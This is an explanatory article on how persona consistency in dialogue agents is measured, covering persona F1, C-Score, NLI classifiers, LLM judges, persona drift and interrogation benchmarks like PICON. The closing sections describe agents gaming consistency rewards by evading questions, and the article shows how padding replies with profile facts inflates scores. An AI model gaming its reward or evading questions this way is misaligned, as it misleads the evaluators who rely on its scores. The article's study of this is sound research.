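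Under the simplified formula, lengthening a reply raises F1 if the share of profile words among the added content words is more than half the current F1. At a typical score of 0.08, that share must exceed 4%, so an extra sentence that mentions any profile fact will nearly always raise the score. If PostKS had added "I am afraid of the dark" to its reply about music, F1 would have risen from 0.50 to 0.71.

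### How the definition changes between papers

A paper that reports persona F1 may have used a different formula from the one above. Miyazaki, Kanno and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Exploration of Evaluation Metrics for Persona Characteristics of Text Utterances*, describe a version that Jiang and colleagues used in 2020 for a dialogue model called PEDNet. It compares the reply with each profile sentence separately and keeps the best match:

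recall = maxᵢ |W_Y ∩ W_dᵢ| / |W_dᵢ|

precision = maxᵢ |W_Y ∩ W_dᵢ| / |W_Y|

Here W_dᵢ is the set of content words in profile sentence i. The PostKS reply contains all three content words of "Rock music is my favorite", so its recall rises to 1. Its precision stays at 3/5, and F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If the agent adds that it is afraid of the dark, precision falls to 3/7 and F1 to 0.60, whereas the same addition raised the score in the original version. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether an agent that lists several facts about itself scores higher or lower than one that stays on topic.

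Ma and colleagues compared the reply with the person's past messages, because their system, DHAP, learns from those messages and has no written profile. They reported the score as a percentage. DHAP scored 7.013 on Weibo and 4.639 on Reddit, compared with 1.698 and 0.516 for a model without personal information. The Weibo score, 0.070 as a fraction, is not directly comparable with the 0.0870 of PostKS, which measures overlap with a few sentences of biography rather than with a person's old comments and their favourite turns of phrase.

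Words that DHAP copies from the person's past replies also raise its Persona F1, which gives it some advantage over systems that can't copy. Removing the general profile lowered its Weibo score to 6.179, and removing the profile that changes with the topic lowered it to 6.286, so copying does not account for the whole score. The lower scores on Reddit may be partly due to longer histories, which lower recall. The Reddit data contains about 77 messages per user, compared with about 29 in the Weibo data.

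The calculation also depends on how a program prepares the text. If the program kept stopwords, the reply "I am good. How are you?" would share "I" and "am" with the example profile and score 0.21, although it reveals nothing about the agent. With stopwords removed, the reply scores 0. Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so a program first has to split the text into words, and different programs may split it differently.

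A researcher can calculate F1 for each reply and average the results, or average precision and recall across replies first and calculate F1 from those averages. For PostKS, the second method would give 0.0905. Lian and colleagues report 0.0870, which suggests that they averaged F1 over individual replies.

Chen and colleagues warn that differences in data preparation and implementation make it hard to compare results across papers. Of the 17 systems in their survey, three used persona F1, and in two of those the persona described the user. Word overlap is even less suitable for user personas, because a reply can use the profile well without repeating any of its words. For example, an assistant might suggest a lentil curry to a vegetarian user who asks what to cook.

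### Persona coverage

In persona F1, "music" counts as much as "broccoli", although "broccoli" is rarer and a better sign that the reply draws on this particular profile. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Persona Information for Diverse Generation of Conversational Responses*, introduced persona coverage, which gives rarer words more weight. The weight of a word w depends on its estimated frequency, tf:

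weight(w) = 1 / (1 + log(1 + tf(w)))

tf(w) = 1,000,000 / rank(w)^1.07

The rank is the word's position in a list that runs from the most common word to the rarest. With natural logarithms, the 1,000th word has a weight of about 0.13 and the 10,000th about 0.20. For a reply y and a profile sentence p that share the set of words W, the score is:

S(y, p) = (sum of the weights of the words in W) / |W|

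The system calculates S for every profile sentence and keeps the highest value. If the model generates several replies to the same message, the system averages their values.

The formula divides by the number of shared words, so it gives their average weight, and sharing more words does not always raise the score. Suppose "broccoli" ranks 10,000th in the list and the other profile words all rank around 1,000th. "I don't like broccoli" then scores 0.20, because "broccoli" is the only word it shares with the profile. "I hate broccoli" repeats the profile exactly but scores only 0.17, because "hate" is more common and lowers the average.

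Ma and colleagues use the same name for a different formula. They divide the total weight of the shared words by the length of the reply, so sharing more words does raise the score and padding lowers it. The table gives the example replies' scores under all four formulas. The scores in the last two columns use the assumed word ranks and exclude stopwords from the shared words. In the last column, the profile sentences count as past messages.

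| Reply | Persona F1, whole profile | Persona F1, best sentence | Coverage, Song | Coverage, Ma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| I love rock music. What is your favorite band? | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.045 |
| The same, plus "I am afraid of the dark." | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.027 |
| I hate rock music. Broccoli is my favorite. | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.051 |
| I don't like broccoli. What about you? | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.029 |
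| I like all kinds of music. What do you do? | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Guitar bands are what I like best. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

In every column, the reply that reverses the agent's tastes scores at least as high as the good answer, and the faithful paraphrase scores 0.

Song and colleagues reported a coverage of 0.0167 for their own model with one reply per message, compared with 0.0026 for a model without a persona. With five replies per message, the scores rose to 0.0410 and 0.0057. An average over replies generated in the same way should not rise just because there are more of them, so the published scores may not follow the printed formula exactly. DHAP's coverage on Weibo was 0.144, which is barely comparable with Song and colleagues' scores because the formulas and profiles were different.

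### Persona distance

*A Personalized Dialogue Generator with Implicit User Persona Detection* (2022) introduced a score that can give credit for related words. It uses word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words from similar contexts. After removing stopwords and selecting keywords, a program finds the most similar reply keyword for each profile keyword and averages these similarities:

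persona distance = averageᵢ [maxⱼ similarity(pᵢ, rⱼ)]

Here pᵢ is a profile keyword and rⱼ is a reply keyword. Despite its name, persona distance is higher when the keywords are more similar. Suppose the profile keywords are "rock" and "music" and the reply keywords are "guitar" and "bands". If the best match for "rock" has a similarity of 0.5 and the best match for "music" has 0.6, persona distance is 0.55. Persona F1 would be 0.

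Unrelated words usually have some similarity too, so the score rarely gets near 0. In the paper's tests on ConvAI2 data, which used the user's profile, two models without a persona scored 0.246 and 0.258, and the new model scored 0.401. Human raters also judged the new model's replies the most relevant to the user's persona and the two persona-free models' replies the least relevant.

Persona distance still doesn't measure whether a reply is consistent with the profile. "Love" and "hate" appear in similar contexts, so word2vec gives them similar vectors, and a reply that reverses the agent's tastes can score well.

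### Agreement with human judgments

Persona F1 ranked the early systems much as people did. Ma and colleagues had annotators judge whether nine models' replies on Weibo data reflected the person's history. Across the models, the annotators' scores and persona F1 had a correlation of about 0.96. The annotators looked for information that the reply shared with the history, which is close to what persona F1 counts. Still, the score could separate systems that used a person's history from systems that mostly ignored it, which was the main question at the time.

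Persona F1 was a less dependable measure of overall quality. In Lian and colleagues' first experiment, ranking the five models by persona F1 gave the same order as ranking them by human rating. But Lost in Conversation had about half the persona F1 of PostKS and a much higher human rating, 1.26 against 0.97. The ratings may come from separate rounds, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in quality.

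For single replies, the evidence is much worse. Miyazaki and colleagues at Sony wanted to filter a large collection of possible lines for a chatbot that plays a fictional character. They had no reference replies to compare the lines with, so they needed a score that didn't require any. They used ten characters from two anime series, *Sword Art Online* and *Case Closed*. Fans wrote conversations in character, and other fans judged whether each character would be likely to say a given line. Five people judged each pairing of line and character, giving it a score from 0 to 5.

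The researchers calculated persona F1 using the best-sentence version and character descriptions from Wikipedia that averaged 20 sentences. Persona F1's correlation with the human scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.13 and was statistically significant for only one character. Persona coverage's correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.09 and was never significant. The researchers' main explanation is that the lines shared few exact words with the descriptions. For example, Kirito's description gives his birthday and says that his aunt and her husband adopted him after his parents died, details he would be unlikely to mention when discussing what film to see.

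Their own scores learn from lines that the characters speak in the series. Persona speaker probability uses a classifier to estimate how likely it is that a given character said the line. Its correlation with the human scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.67. Persona term salience needs no classifier. For a term t (here a pair of neighbouring words) and a character p, it is:

salience(t, p) = (share of p's lines that contain t) × log(number of characters / number of characters who use t)

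If all five characters in a series use a term, the logarithm is 0, so the salience is 0 too. If only one of them uses it, in 10% of their lines, the salience is 0.1 × log 5, or about 0.16. A line's score is the average salience of its terms. This score gave correlations of 0.11 to 0.48. A line containing "ore", a masculine Japanese word for "I", scored high for Kirito, the only male among the five *Sword Art Online* characters.

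This was a hard test for persona F1 because the fans were judging how a character talks, whereas a Persona-Chat profile lists facts, and the lines were not based on the Wikipedia descriptions. Miyazaki and colleagues expected the score to be unsuitable for such lines and put the results in an appendix. But Shin and colleagues also found almost no correlation between persona F1 and people's judgments of how appropriately recent language models had used a persona. The alternatives from Miyazaki and colleagues would not help most developers of personalised dialogue agents, because they require dozens to thousands of lines that the character has already spoken, and a newly invented persona has none.

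## How are contradictions between a reply and a profile detected?

Researchers usually detect contradictions with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which labels a pair of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Persona F1 cannot detect a contradiction such as "I hate rock music. Broccoli is my favorite" from an agent whose profile gives the opposite preferences.

### Dialogue NLI

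*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) adapted NLI to dialogue with a dataset built from Persona-Chat. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first reduced each of 10,832 profile sentences to a triple, made up of two things and the relation between them. "I have a pet dog" becomes (I, have_pet, dog). A program then gave the same triple to a message if the speaker's profile included that sentence and the message either contained "dog" or closely resembled the sentence.

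Fixed rules turned the triples into labels:

- Entailment: both sentences have the same triple. For example, a remark about preparing for chess tournaments entails "I like to play chess".
- Neutral: the sentences concern unrelated facts, such as a car and a pet, or one of them is a greeting or small talk.
- Contradiction: the relations are opposites (liking and disliking cooking), the values are incompatible (short and tall), or the numbers differ (three sisters and four).

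This gave 310,110 training pairs, but the rules made many mistakes. Three people checked each of the 16,500 test pairs, and at least two of them agreed with the rule's label for 75% of the pairs. The figure was only 66% for contradictions based on incompatible values in a message and a profile sentence. The rules treat any two places of residence as incompatible, so "I live in Texas" and "I live in Dallas" could count as a contradiction.

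The best classifier trained on this data labelled 88.2% of the test pairs correctly, and 92.5% of those whose labels people had confirmed. A classifier trained on SNLI, an older dataset based on image captions, labelled only 46.4% of the full test set correctly, while always giving the most common label would score 34.5%. *A Stack-Propagation Framework for Low-Resource Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2024) describes a similar dataset, KvPI, for profiles stored as key-value attributes.

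The classifier compares a reply with each profile sentence separately, so it misses contradictions that depend on two sentences together. For example, if a profile contains "I have one brother" and "I have no sisters", the reply "I have two siblings" contradicts the two sentences combined but neither one alone.

### C-Score

Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning*, turned these labels into a score. For a reply u and profile sentences p₁ to pₘ:

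C(u) = Σⱼ NLI(u, pⱼ)

NLI(u, pⱼ) is +1 if the reply entails the sentence, 0 if it is neutral towards it and −1 if it contradicts it. The table applies the formula to the profile "I hate broccoli. Rock music is my favorite. I am afraid of the dark", using the labels a person would probably give:

| Reply | Broccoli | Rock music | Dark | C-Score | Persona F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| I hate rock music. Broccoli is my favorite. | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0.83 |
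| I love rock music. What is your favorite band? | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Guitar bands are what I like best. | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| I don't like broccoli. What about you? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |

C-Score separates the contradictory reply from the others and gives the paraphrase full credit. But like persona F1, it does not take the conversation into account, so the remark about broccoli scores as well as the two good answers, even though the partner had asked about music.

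In the original tests, replies that people had written for Persona-Chat had an average C-Score of only 0.33. Lin and Madotto's model, which learned each persona from a few dialogues, averaged 0.20, and a model given the written profile averaged 0.07. Human raters, also using a scale from −1 to 1, gave the three 0.23, 0.20 and 0.01. The C-Score ranked weak systems less reliably, as the raters slightly preferred a fourth model that scored 0.00 to the one that scored 0.07.

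C-Score combines consistency and coverage, because a reply can only score above zero by expressing something from the profile. A binary variant, which Chen and colleagues attribute to *Enhancing Personalized Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Latent Variables* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), measures consistency alone. It gives 1 for entailment or neutral and 0 for contradiction. The contradictory reply would total 1 over the three sentences above, and the others would total 3. A reply that mentions nothing from the profile would also total 3.

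Evaluations can also report the share of replies given each of the three labels, as *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering* (2024) does alongside C-Score. An average C-Score of 0 can come from a system that never mentions its profile or from one that contradicts its profile as often as it agrees with it, and the shares distinguish these two cases.

Papers that use the name C-Score may calculate it differently. Lin and Madotto's formula tests whether the reply entails the profile sentence, while the formula in the PAL paper by Li, Liu and colleagues tests whether the profile sentence entails the reply. The direction matters because "I have a dog named Pedro" entails "I have a dog", but not the other way round. The classifiers also differ, with PAL's 84.1% accurate in English, compared with 88.4% for the original.

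### Filtering out contradictions

A system can also use the classifier to choose better replies. Welleck and colleagues started with a model that ranks ready-made replies. When its profile included a love of country music, its top two choices were a remark that it didn't like country and "I hate country music". They lowered the score of each contradictory reply:

new score = s − λ × (s₁ − sₖ) × c

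Here s is the reply's original score, s₁ and sₖ are the scores of the replies ranked first and k-th, and c is the classifier's confidence that the reply contradicts the profile. They set λ to 1 and k to 10. If the top reply scores 0.26, the tenth scores 0.06 and c is 1 for the top reply, its score drops by 0.20 to 0.06, the same as the tenth's.

In a test on family, pets and possessions, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the profile fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. This test favoured the method because it used the same labelling rules as the classifier's training data. In a more independent test, people chatted with both versions, and the estimated share of contradictory messages fell from 25% to 16% after adjustment for differences between raters. Both estimates carry considerable uncertainty.

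SimOAP, from 2023, applied a similar idea to models that write their own replies. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the system generates many candidates, keeps those that share distinctive words with the conversation, then uses an NLI classifier to select for consistency. Li, Liu and colleagues tried it with 1,000 candidates per reply. SimOAP raised the C-Score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.611 to 0.680 but lowered GPT-2's from 0.333 to 0.170. Many of GPT-2's candidates contained meaningless symbols, and the filters let some through.

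### Training against contradictions

Filtering leaves the model as likely to generate contradictions as before. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, found that their dialogue model, trained in the usual way, assigned higher probability to contradictions than to neutral sentences. Its perplexity was 12.5 for contradictions and 36.7 for neutral sentences, where lower perplexity means higher probability.

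A model can assign a lower perplexity to a contradiction than to a correct paraphrase, which means it rates the contradiction as more likely. One suggested reason is that a contradiction often repeats most of the words of the sentence it contradicts. In one example, a speaker mentions working in real estate for 12 years. The model assigned a perplexity of 3.1 to a near-copy that changed the figure to 15, and 3.9 to a correct paraphrase.

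Unlikelihood training uses contradictory pairs from Dialogue NLI as examples of what not to write. For each word of a contradictory sentence, the loss is:

loss = −log(1 − p(word))

The loss is 2.30 if the model gives a word in a contradictory reply a probability of 0.9, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. Training therefore pushes the probability down, while ordinary training on good replies keeps the model fluent. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of ordinary Persona-Chat dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. With a full conversation as context, the perplexity of contradictions rose less, from 35.9 to 63.5.

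*Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019) used an NLI classifier in reinforcement learning, so that a dialogue model could learn from how the classifier labelled its replies.

*BoB* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined unlikelihood training with a model that has two decoders. The first decoder drafts a reply from the profile and the partner's message, and the second revises it using only the profile. Because the second decoder doesn't need the partner's message, it can learn from general NLI pairs, which are much more common than dialogues with profiles. When a profile mentioned a son in junior high school and the partner asked about children, GPT-2 answered "No kids", while BoB answered that it had a son in the eighth grade.

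Song, Wang and colleagues also reported the perplexity gap:

ΔP = perplexity of contradictory replies − perplexity of entailed replies

BoB's gap was 76.1 (83.4 − 7.3), compared with 8.2 (20.2 − 12.0) for GPT-2 trained on the same dialogues. Removing unlikelihood training reduced BoB's gap to 7.8, so this training accounts for almost all of the difference.

BoB's own replies improved much less than the perplexity gap suggests. BoB's C-Score was 17.18 and GPT-2's was 15.88. These scores were apparently multiplied by 100, since a profile of about five sentences cannot produce an average of 17. Human raters gave BoB 0.60 for persona consistency and GPT-2 0.47, on a scale from −1 to 1. The perplexity gap measures how probable prepared replies are under a model, and BoB's training targets this gap directly. It doesn't show how often the model contradicts its profile when it generates its own replies.

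*Learning to Memorize Entailment and Discourse Relations for Persona-Consistent Dialogues* (2023) introduced LMEDR, which adds two learned memories to the language model BART. One stores patterns of entailment from NLI data, and the other patterns in how replies follow from a conversation. A constraint during training keeps the two memories separate. The model uses both when it processes a profile and a message.

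BoB and LMEDR are now mainly of historical interest. In the PAL tests, GPT-3.5 with only a prompt got a higher C-Score than LMEDR. But researchers still use the classifiers, mostly to evaluate replies. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025), for example, averages C-Score over all of a speaker's messages in a dialogue.

Some recent systems also use NLI to write replies. In *MoCoRP* (Lee, Choi and Lee, 2025), one language model drafts a reply, and a classifier trained on Dialogue NLI labels the relation between the draft and each profile sentence. A second language model then receives these labels as text, together with the profile and conversation, and writes the final reply.

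### Where C-Score goes wrong

Most replies are unrelated to most profile sentences. Lee and colleagues found that 84% of the pairs of replies and profile sentences in the ConvAI2 data were neutral and that contradictions were very rare, so even a fairly accurate classifier can report more false contradictions than real ones. Suppose 1,000 pairs include 840 neutral ones and 10 contradictions. A classifier that labels 3% of the neutral pairs as contradictions produces about 25 false alarms, more than twice the number of real contradictions.

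There may be even less profile-related content to measure outside Persona-Chat. Annotators for the BoB study found that only 1% of a random sample of Weibo replies related to the speaker's profile. All the systems had C-Scores close to zero on this data, and BoB scored lower than Lost in Conversation, the older ConvAI2 entrant.

Because C-Score is a sum, an agent can also raise it by mentioning more persona facts. "I love rock music, I hate broccoli and I'm afraid of the dark" scores 3, while a natural answer about rock music scores 1. *Generating Personalized Dialogue via Multi-Task Meta-Learning* (2021) treats a higher C-Score as a sign that replies include more persona information, but warns that weighting the persona too heavily in training would make replies largely incoherent. A high C-Score is therefore hard to interpret for recent models that already tend to overuse their personas.

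The classifier can also carry over mistakes from its training data. In the PAL study, an agent with the profile sentence "I work in the healthcare industry" replied that it was a nurse in Texas. The reply got a C-Score of −1, although nurses work in healthcare and nothing in the profile ruled out Texas. Both human annotators gave it a middling 2 out of 3 for persona consistency. The low score is possibly because Dialogue NLI treats different jobs as contradictory, so a classifier trained on such labels may not treat "nurse" as a more specific description of the same work.

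The classifier can also score garbled text too highly. *PersonaPKT* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared eight ways of training GPT-2 on Persona-Chat. The method with the highest C-Score on the main set of personas, 0.28, produced many replies that repeated a phrase from the persona. Human raters gave it only 0.12 for consistency, and it was the least fluent of the eight.

Han, Guo and colleagues blame repetitions of "he is a preacher", which raters tended to ignore. But the reply they print mentions once that the speaker's father is a preacher, which fits the profile, and then repeats "I am a preacher" three times, although the profile says that the speaker teaches first grade. Repetition can't raise the score directly, because each profile sentence counts only once. The problem is more likely that the classifier accepts replies containing the right keywords even when they make little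 sense.

C-Score was more dependable for the other systems. It correlated with human ratings at about 0.81 across all eight systems, and at 0.95 without the repetitive one. Much of that agreement comes from two systems that scored near zero on both measures because they had no information about the persona's content. C-Score can therefore show whether a system uses its persona at all, but it is less reliable for judging which of two systems that do use it is more consistent.

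### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can read the whole profile and the conversation together, so it could catch contradictions that depend on two sentences. It probably also knows background facts, such as that nurses work in healthcare. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an LLM judge because, it argues, pre-trained classifiers may miss subtle contradictions. The judge labels each reply 1 if it is consistent with the persona and 0 if not.

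That argument is plausible, but direct comparisons of classifiers and LLM judges on persona contradictions seem scarce. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) has related evidence on personality profiles. With one of its prompts, a model rates a reply's consistency with the profile and conversation from 1 to 5. The paper also checks a more structured method, PRISM, against human labels for individual dimensions of a profile. With a Llama model as the evaluator, PRISM's first choice was correct in 63.3% to 75.3% of cases, depending on the dataset.

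These figures are not comparable with the 88% accuracy of a Dialogue NLI classifier, because judging whether a reply suits a personality is harder than spotting a reply that names the wrong favourite food. A fair test would run both methods on the same replies from current models, with people labelling the contradictions. It would also need many neutral replies, since a method that works well on balanced data may still raise too many false alarms in ordinary conversation.

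## How is consistency measured over a whole conversation?

Suppose an agent's profile contains nothing about siblings. In its third reply the agent mentions a sister, and in its twentieth it says that it is an only child. C-Score compares each reply only with the profile, so it does not detect the contradiction. Detecting it requires also comparing the agent's replies with one another. Recent studies mostly use an LLM judge for this.

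### Three conversation scores

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) proposed three such scores in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents simulate people, such as patients, so that developers can train and test other AI systems on them. The judge J, Llama 3.1 70B, returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they are not. For an agent with persona P and replies r₁ to r_T:

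prompt-to-line = (1/T) × Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) × Σₜ₌₂ min_{i<t} J(rᵢ, rₜ)

Q&A = (1/(TK)) × Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜ,ₖ)

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that fit the persona. The judge sees each reply without the conversation around it. In one example, the persona is Ethan, a sustainability coordinator at a Wisconsin brewery. The judge flagged the agent's claims that it came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue. But the judge accepted a later remark about five years with "the non-profit", probably because that line alone doesn't show that the non-profit is the invented rescue organisation. Three of the five replies passed, for a score of 0.6.

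Line-to-line consistency detects the contradiction about the sister. Because the formula takes a minimum, a reply counts as consistent only if it conflicts with none of the agent's earlier replies. In practice, the judge reads the conversation so far and lists the conflicting lines, so 30 replies need 29 judgments instead of 435 pairwise comparisons. A single contradiction has little effect on the score, though. If the only conflict in 20 replies is about the sister, the score is 18/19, or 0.95. The judge also doesn't see the persona for this metric, so an agent that repeated the claim about Ethan's rescue career throughout the conversation could score 1.

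For Q&A consistency, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona (K = 5), with correct answers aₖ. The agent answers them at each turn t, and âₜ,ₖ is its answer to question k. Its answers could reveal that a simulated patient who should avoid crowds now claims to enjoy them. However, the agent still has its persona in the prompt, so it can answer correctly even if it behaves differently in the conversation. The questions cover only what the persona contains, so they also miss the sister.

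### Checking the judge against people

Abdulhai and colleagues had 30 annotators rate lines of dialogue from 1 to 6 for consistency, and counted 4 or more as consistent. According to the paper's tables, the judge agreed with the annotators 80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 for the judge and 0.30 among the annotators. The paper's text gives lower figures, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.06. The judge does better in both versions, but matching annotators who agree so little with one another is weak evidence that a judge is right. For Q&A consistency in casual conversation, the judge agreed with people only 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

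The paper's examples include some plain mistakes by the judge. In one, a student who likes to connect ideas across subjects asks about Greek tragedy. The judge was meant to answer YES if a line contradicted the persona. Three times it answered YES even though its explanation was that the student's question fitted this learning style. The conversation scored 0.4, but would have scored 1 if the judge's answers had matched its explanations.

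The judge also treated missing information as a contradiction. It flagged Ethan's story about a cliff rescue because his background mentioned no climbing or rescue work. Ethan had departed from his persona here, but the same reasoning would penalise an agent for any harmless detail its profile doesn't cover.

### Using consistency as a reward

The researchers then used the judge to train an agent. They first generated about 39,000 lines of dialogue in three settings: casual conversation, a student with a teacher, and a patient with a therapist. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B played the roles.

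They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these dialogues, first with next-token prediction and then with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In PPO, the model writes a reply to the conversation so far, and the judge gives the reply a reward. Training makes replies more likely if they earn more reward than expected, but limits how much the model changes at each step. The researchers rewarded only prompt-to-line consistency, which they thought matched human judgment best and needed less computation. But in their own table, the judge agreed with people more often on line-to-line consistency (91% on average) than on prompt-to-line consistency (84%).

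The table gives prompt-to-line scores. KTO is an alternative to PPO that learns from existing replies labelled good or bad.

| Setting | Before training | Next-token training | KTO | PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Casual conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

PPO raised the scores by 58.5%, 20.6% and 37.6%. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing over next-token training in casual conversation, but it made a large difference for the student and the patient. The share of inconsistent replies fell by 72% for the patient and by at least 95% in the other settings, more than the "over 55%" in the paper's abstract. But the same judge supplied the rewards and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to produce replies that this judge scores highly.

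Larger models also had difficulty playing the patient. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B scored above 0.97 in casual conversation but only 0.64 and 0.46 as patients. Simulated patients with depression often become cheerful after a turn or two, perhaps because developers train language models to be positive and helpful.

Real patients sometimes improve, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may penalise a justified change. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) addresses this by instructing the judge to accept a revised preference if the dialogue clearly establishes a lasting change.

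### Drift over long conversations

Researchers call the gradual loss of an assigned persona "persona drift". Before training, the prompt-to-line score of the Llama model playing a patient fell from 0.74 in 10-line conversations to 0.57 in 60-line ones. After PPO training, it fell only from 0.95 to 0.88. In casual conversation, however, the untrained model's score rose with length, from 0.49 to 0.71.

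Line-to-line consistency also rose for Llama and Mistral as conversations got longer, even though their prompt-to-line scores generally fell. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that once an agent has left its persona, its inconsistent replies tend to agree with one another. If so, a high line-to-line score can mean that the agent has settled into the wrong character.

Two language models produced these conversations, so drift could come from the conversation's length or from the models influencing each other. *Persistent Personas?* removes the second possibility by using prepared user messages. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The messages were interview questions about the character in some conversations and real users' requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe, in others. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and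 added the same test questions after each cut, so they could measure the effect of length without generating thousands of long dialogues.

The models followed their personas less closely as both kinds of conversation went on, and the decline was faster when users asked for help with tasks. Their replies became more like those they would write without a persona, and the number of word patterns distinguishing the two kinds of reply fell by 41%. Larger models also drifted, but less. None of the conversations filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, so the persona was still in the input. The drift may occur because the persona's influence weakens as the rest of the input grows. A model told to tutor by asking questions might therefore start giving answers.

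Fine-tuning may help by storing the persona in the model itself. In *EduPersona*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025) scored each reply from a simulated student on a scale of 0 to 1 and averaged the scores over ten turns. Once the persona instructions were no longer in the input, GPT-4o averaged 0.48 and a fine-tuned Qwen3 averaged 0.92. This comparison puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because a developer would normally leave the instructions in its prompt.

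Measuring drift by asking an agent about its persona can remind the agent of that persona. *SPASM* (2026) therefore asks a separate copy of the agent fixed questions before each turn, so the answers never enter the conversation.

### Interrogating an agent

In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) keep their questions in the conversation so that the agent must deal with the consequences of its own answers. They borrow three principles from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities: asking logically connected questions, checking the answers against outside facts, and repeating questions later.

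The session starts with ten questions about matters such as birth year, work and children. GPT-5 then asks 40 follow-up questions, each based on what the agent has said so far. GPT-5.1 picks out claims that a web search could check. Finally, the system repeats the first ten questions. In one chain:

1. The questioner asks for the code of the course the agent taught last semester.
2. The agent replies that, as a full-time professor, it taught CS 161 at UC Berkeley.
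3. The system searches the web for CS 161 and asks whether the agent means Berkeley's computer security course. The agent confirms this.
4. The questioner asks whether the position is full-time or part-time. The agent replies that it is a part-time professor, contradicting its earlier answer.

The same agent gives its birth year as both 1967 and 1983 in the course of the session.

Some contradictions appear only when several answers are considered together. One agent named its spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on its marriage certificate. Any two of these statements could be true, but not all three. The line-to-line formula would miss this contradiction because it compares replies in pairs. PICON's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each answer with all the previous ones.

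Refusing to answer is an easy way to avoid contradictions, so internal consistency combines two measures:

internal consistency = 2 × cooperativeness × non-contradiction / (cooperativeness + non-contradiction)

Cooperativeness is the share of questions that get a substantive answer. Non-contradiction is the share of replies, counted after the first substantive one, that don't contradict anything earlier. An agent that scores 0.2 on cooperativeness and 1 on non-contradiction gets a combined score of 0.33, whereas a simple average would give it 0.6.

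External consistency combines two other measures in the same way: how often the agent makes claims that a web search can check, and how often the search results don't refute them. One agent failed by giving a tour company's web address with a domain that didn't exist. Retest consistency is the share of the first ten questions that get the same answer when asked again.

### How the agents compared with people

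Kim and colleagues interviewed ten personas from each of eight sources and gave 63 people the same interview. One source was Character.ai, a commercial service, where the personas were public figures. Two others were fine-tuned models: OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, which Abdulhai and colleagues trained for consistency. The other five sources supply written personas or personal data, which Kim and colleagues used with Gemini 3 Flash.

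| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
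| Twin-2K-500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

No group of agents matched people on all three kinds of consistency. Five groups contradicted themselves less often than people did, but they also answered fewer questions. People scored only 0.66 for external consistency, mainly because a web search can't confirm much of an ordinary person's life. Their retest score was below 1 partly because the judge counted "I already answered that" as a changed answer. The human participants were mostly Korean and joined through personal contacts, so they may not represent people in general.

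In a smaller test, the researchers kept all the questions on one subject, such as education or work. Some agents stopped giving useful answers. Others, including the one from Character.ai, kept answering but invented details that contradicted one another. Agents with broader profiles generally did better, perhaps because they had less to invent.

### Does rewarding consistency make an agent evasive?

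A reward for avoiding contradictions can favour evasive replies. If the judge would accept a specific answer 90% of the time and "I'd rather not say" 99% of the time, the specific answer earns 0.90 on average and the evasive one 0.99. Training would therefore push the model towards evasion.

Consistent LLM fits this pattern, as it rarely contradicted itself but gave a substantive answer to only one question in five. Many of its replies had nothing to do with the question. It gave the same answer to a repeated question only 14% of the time, so training for one kind of consistency did not produce another.

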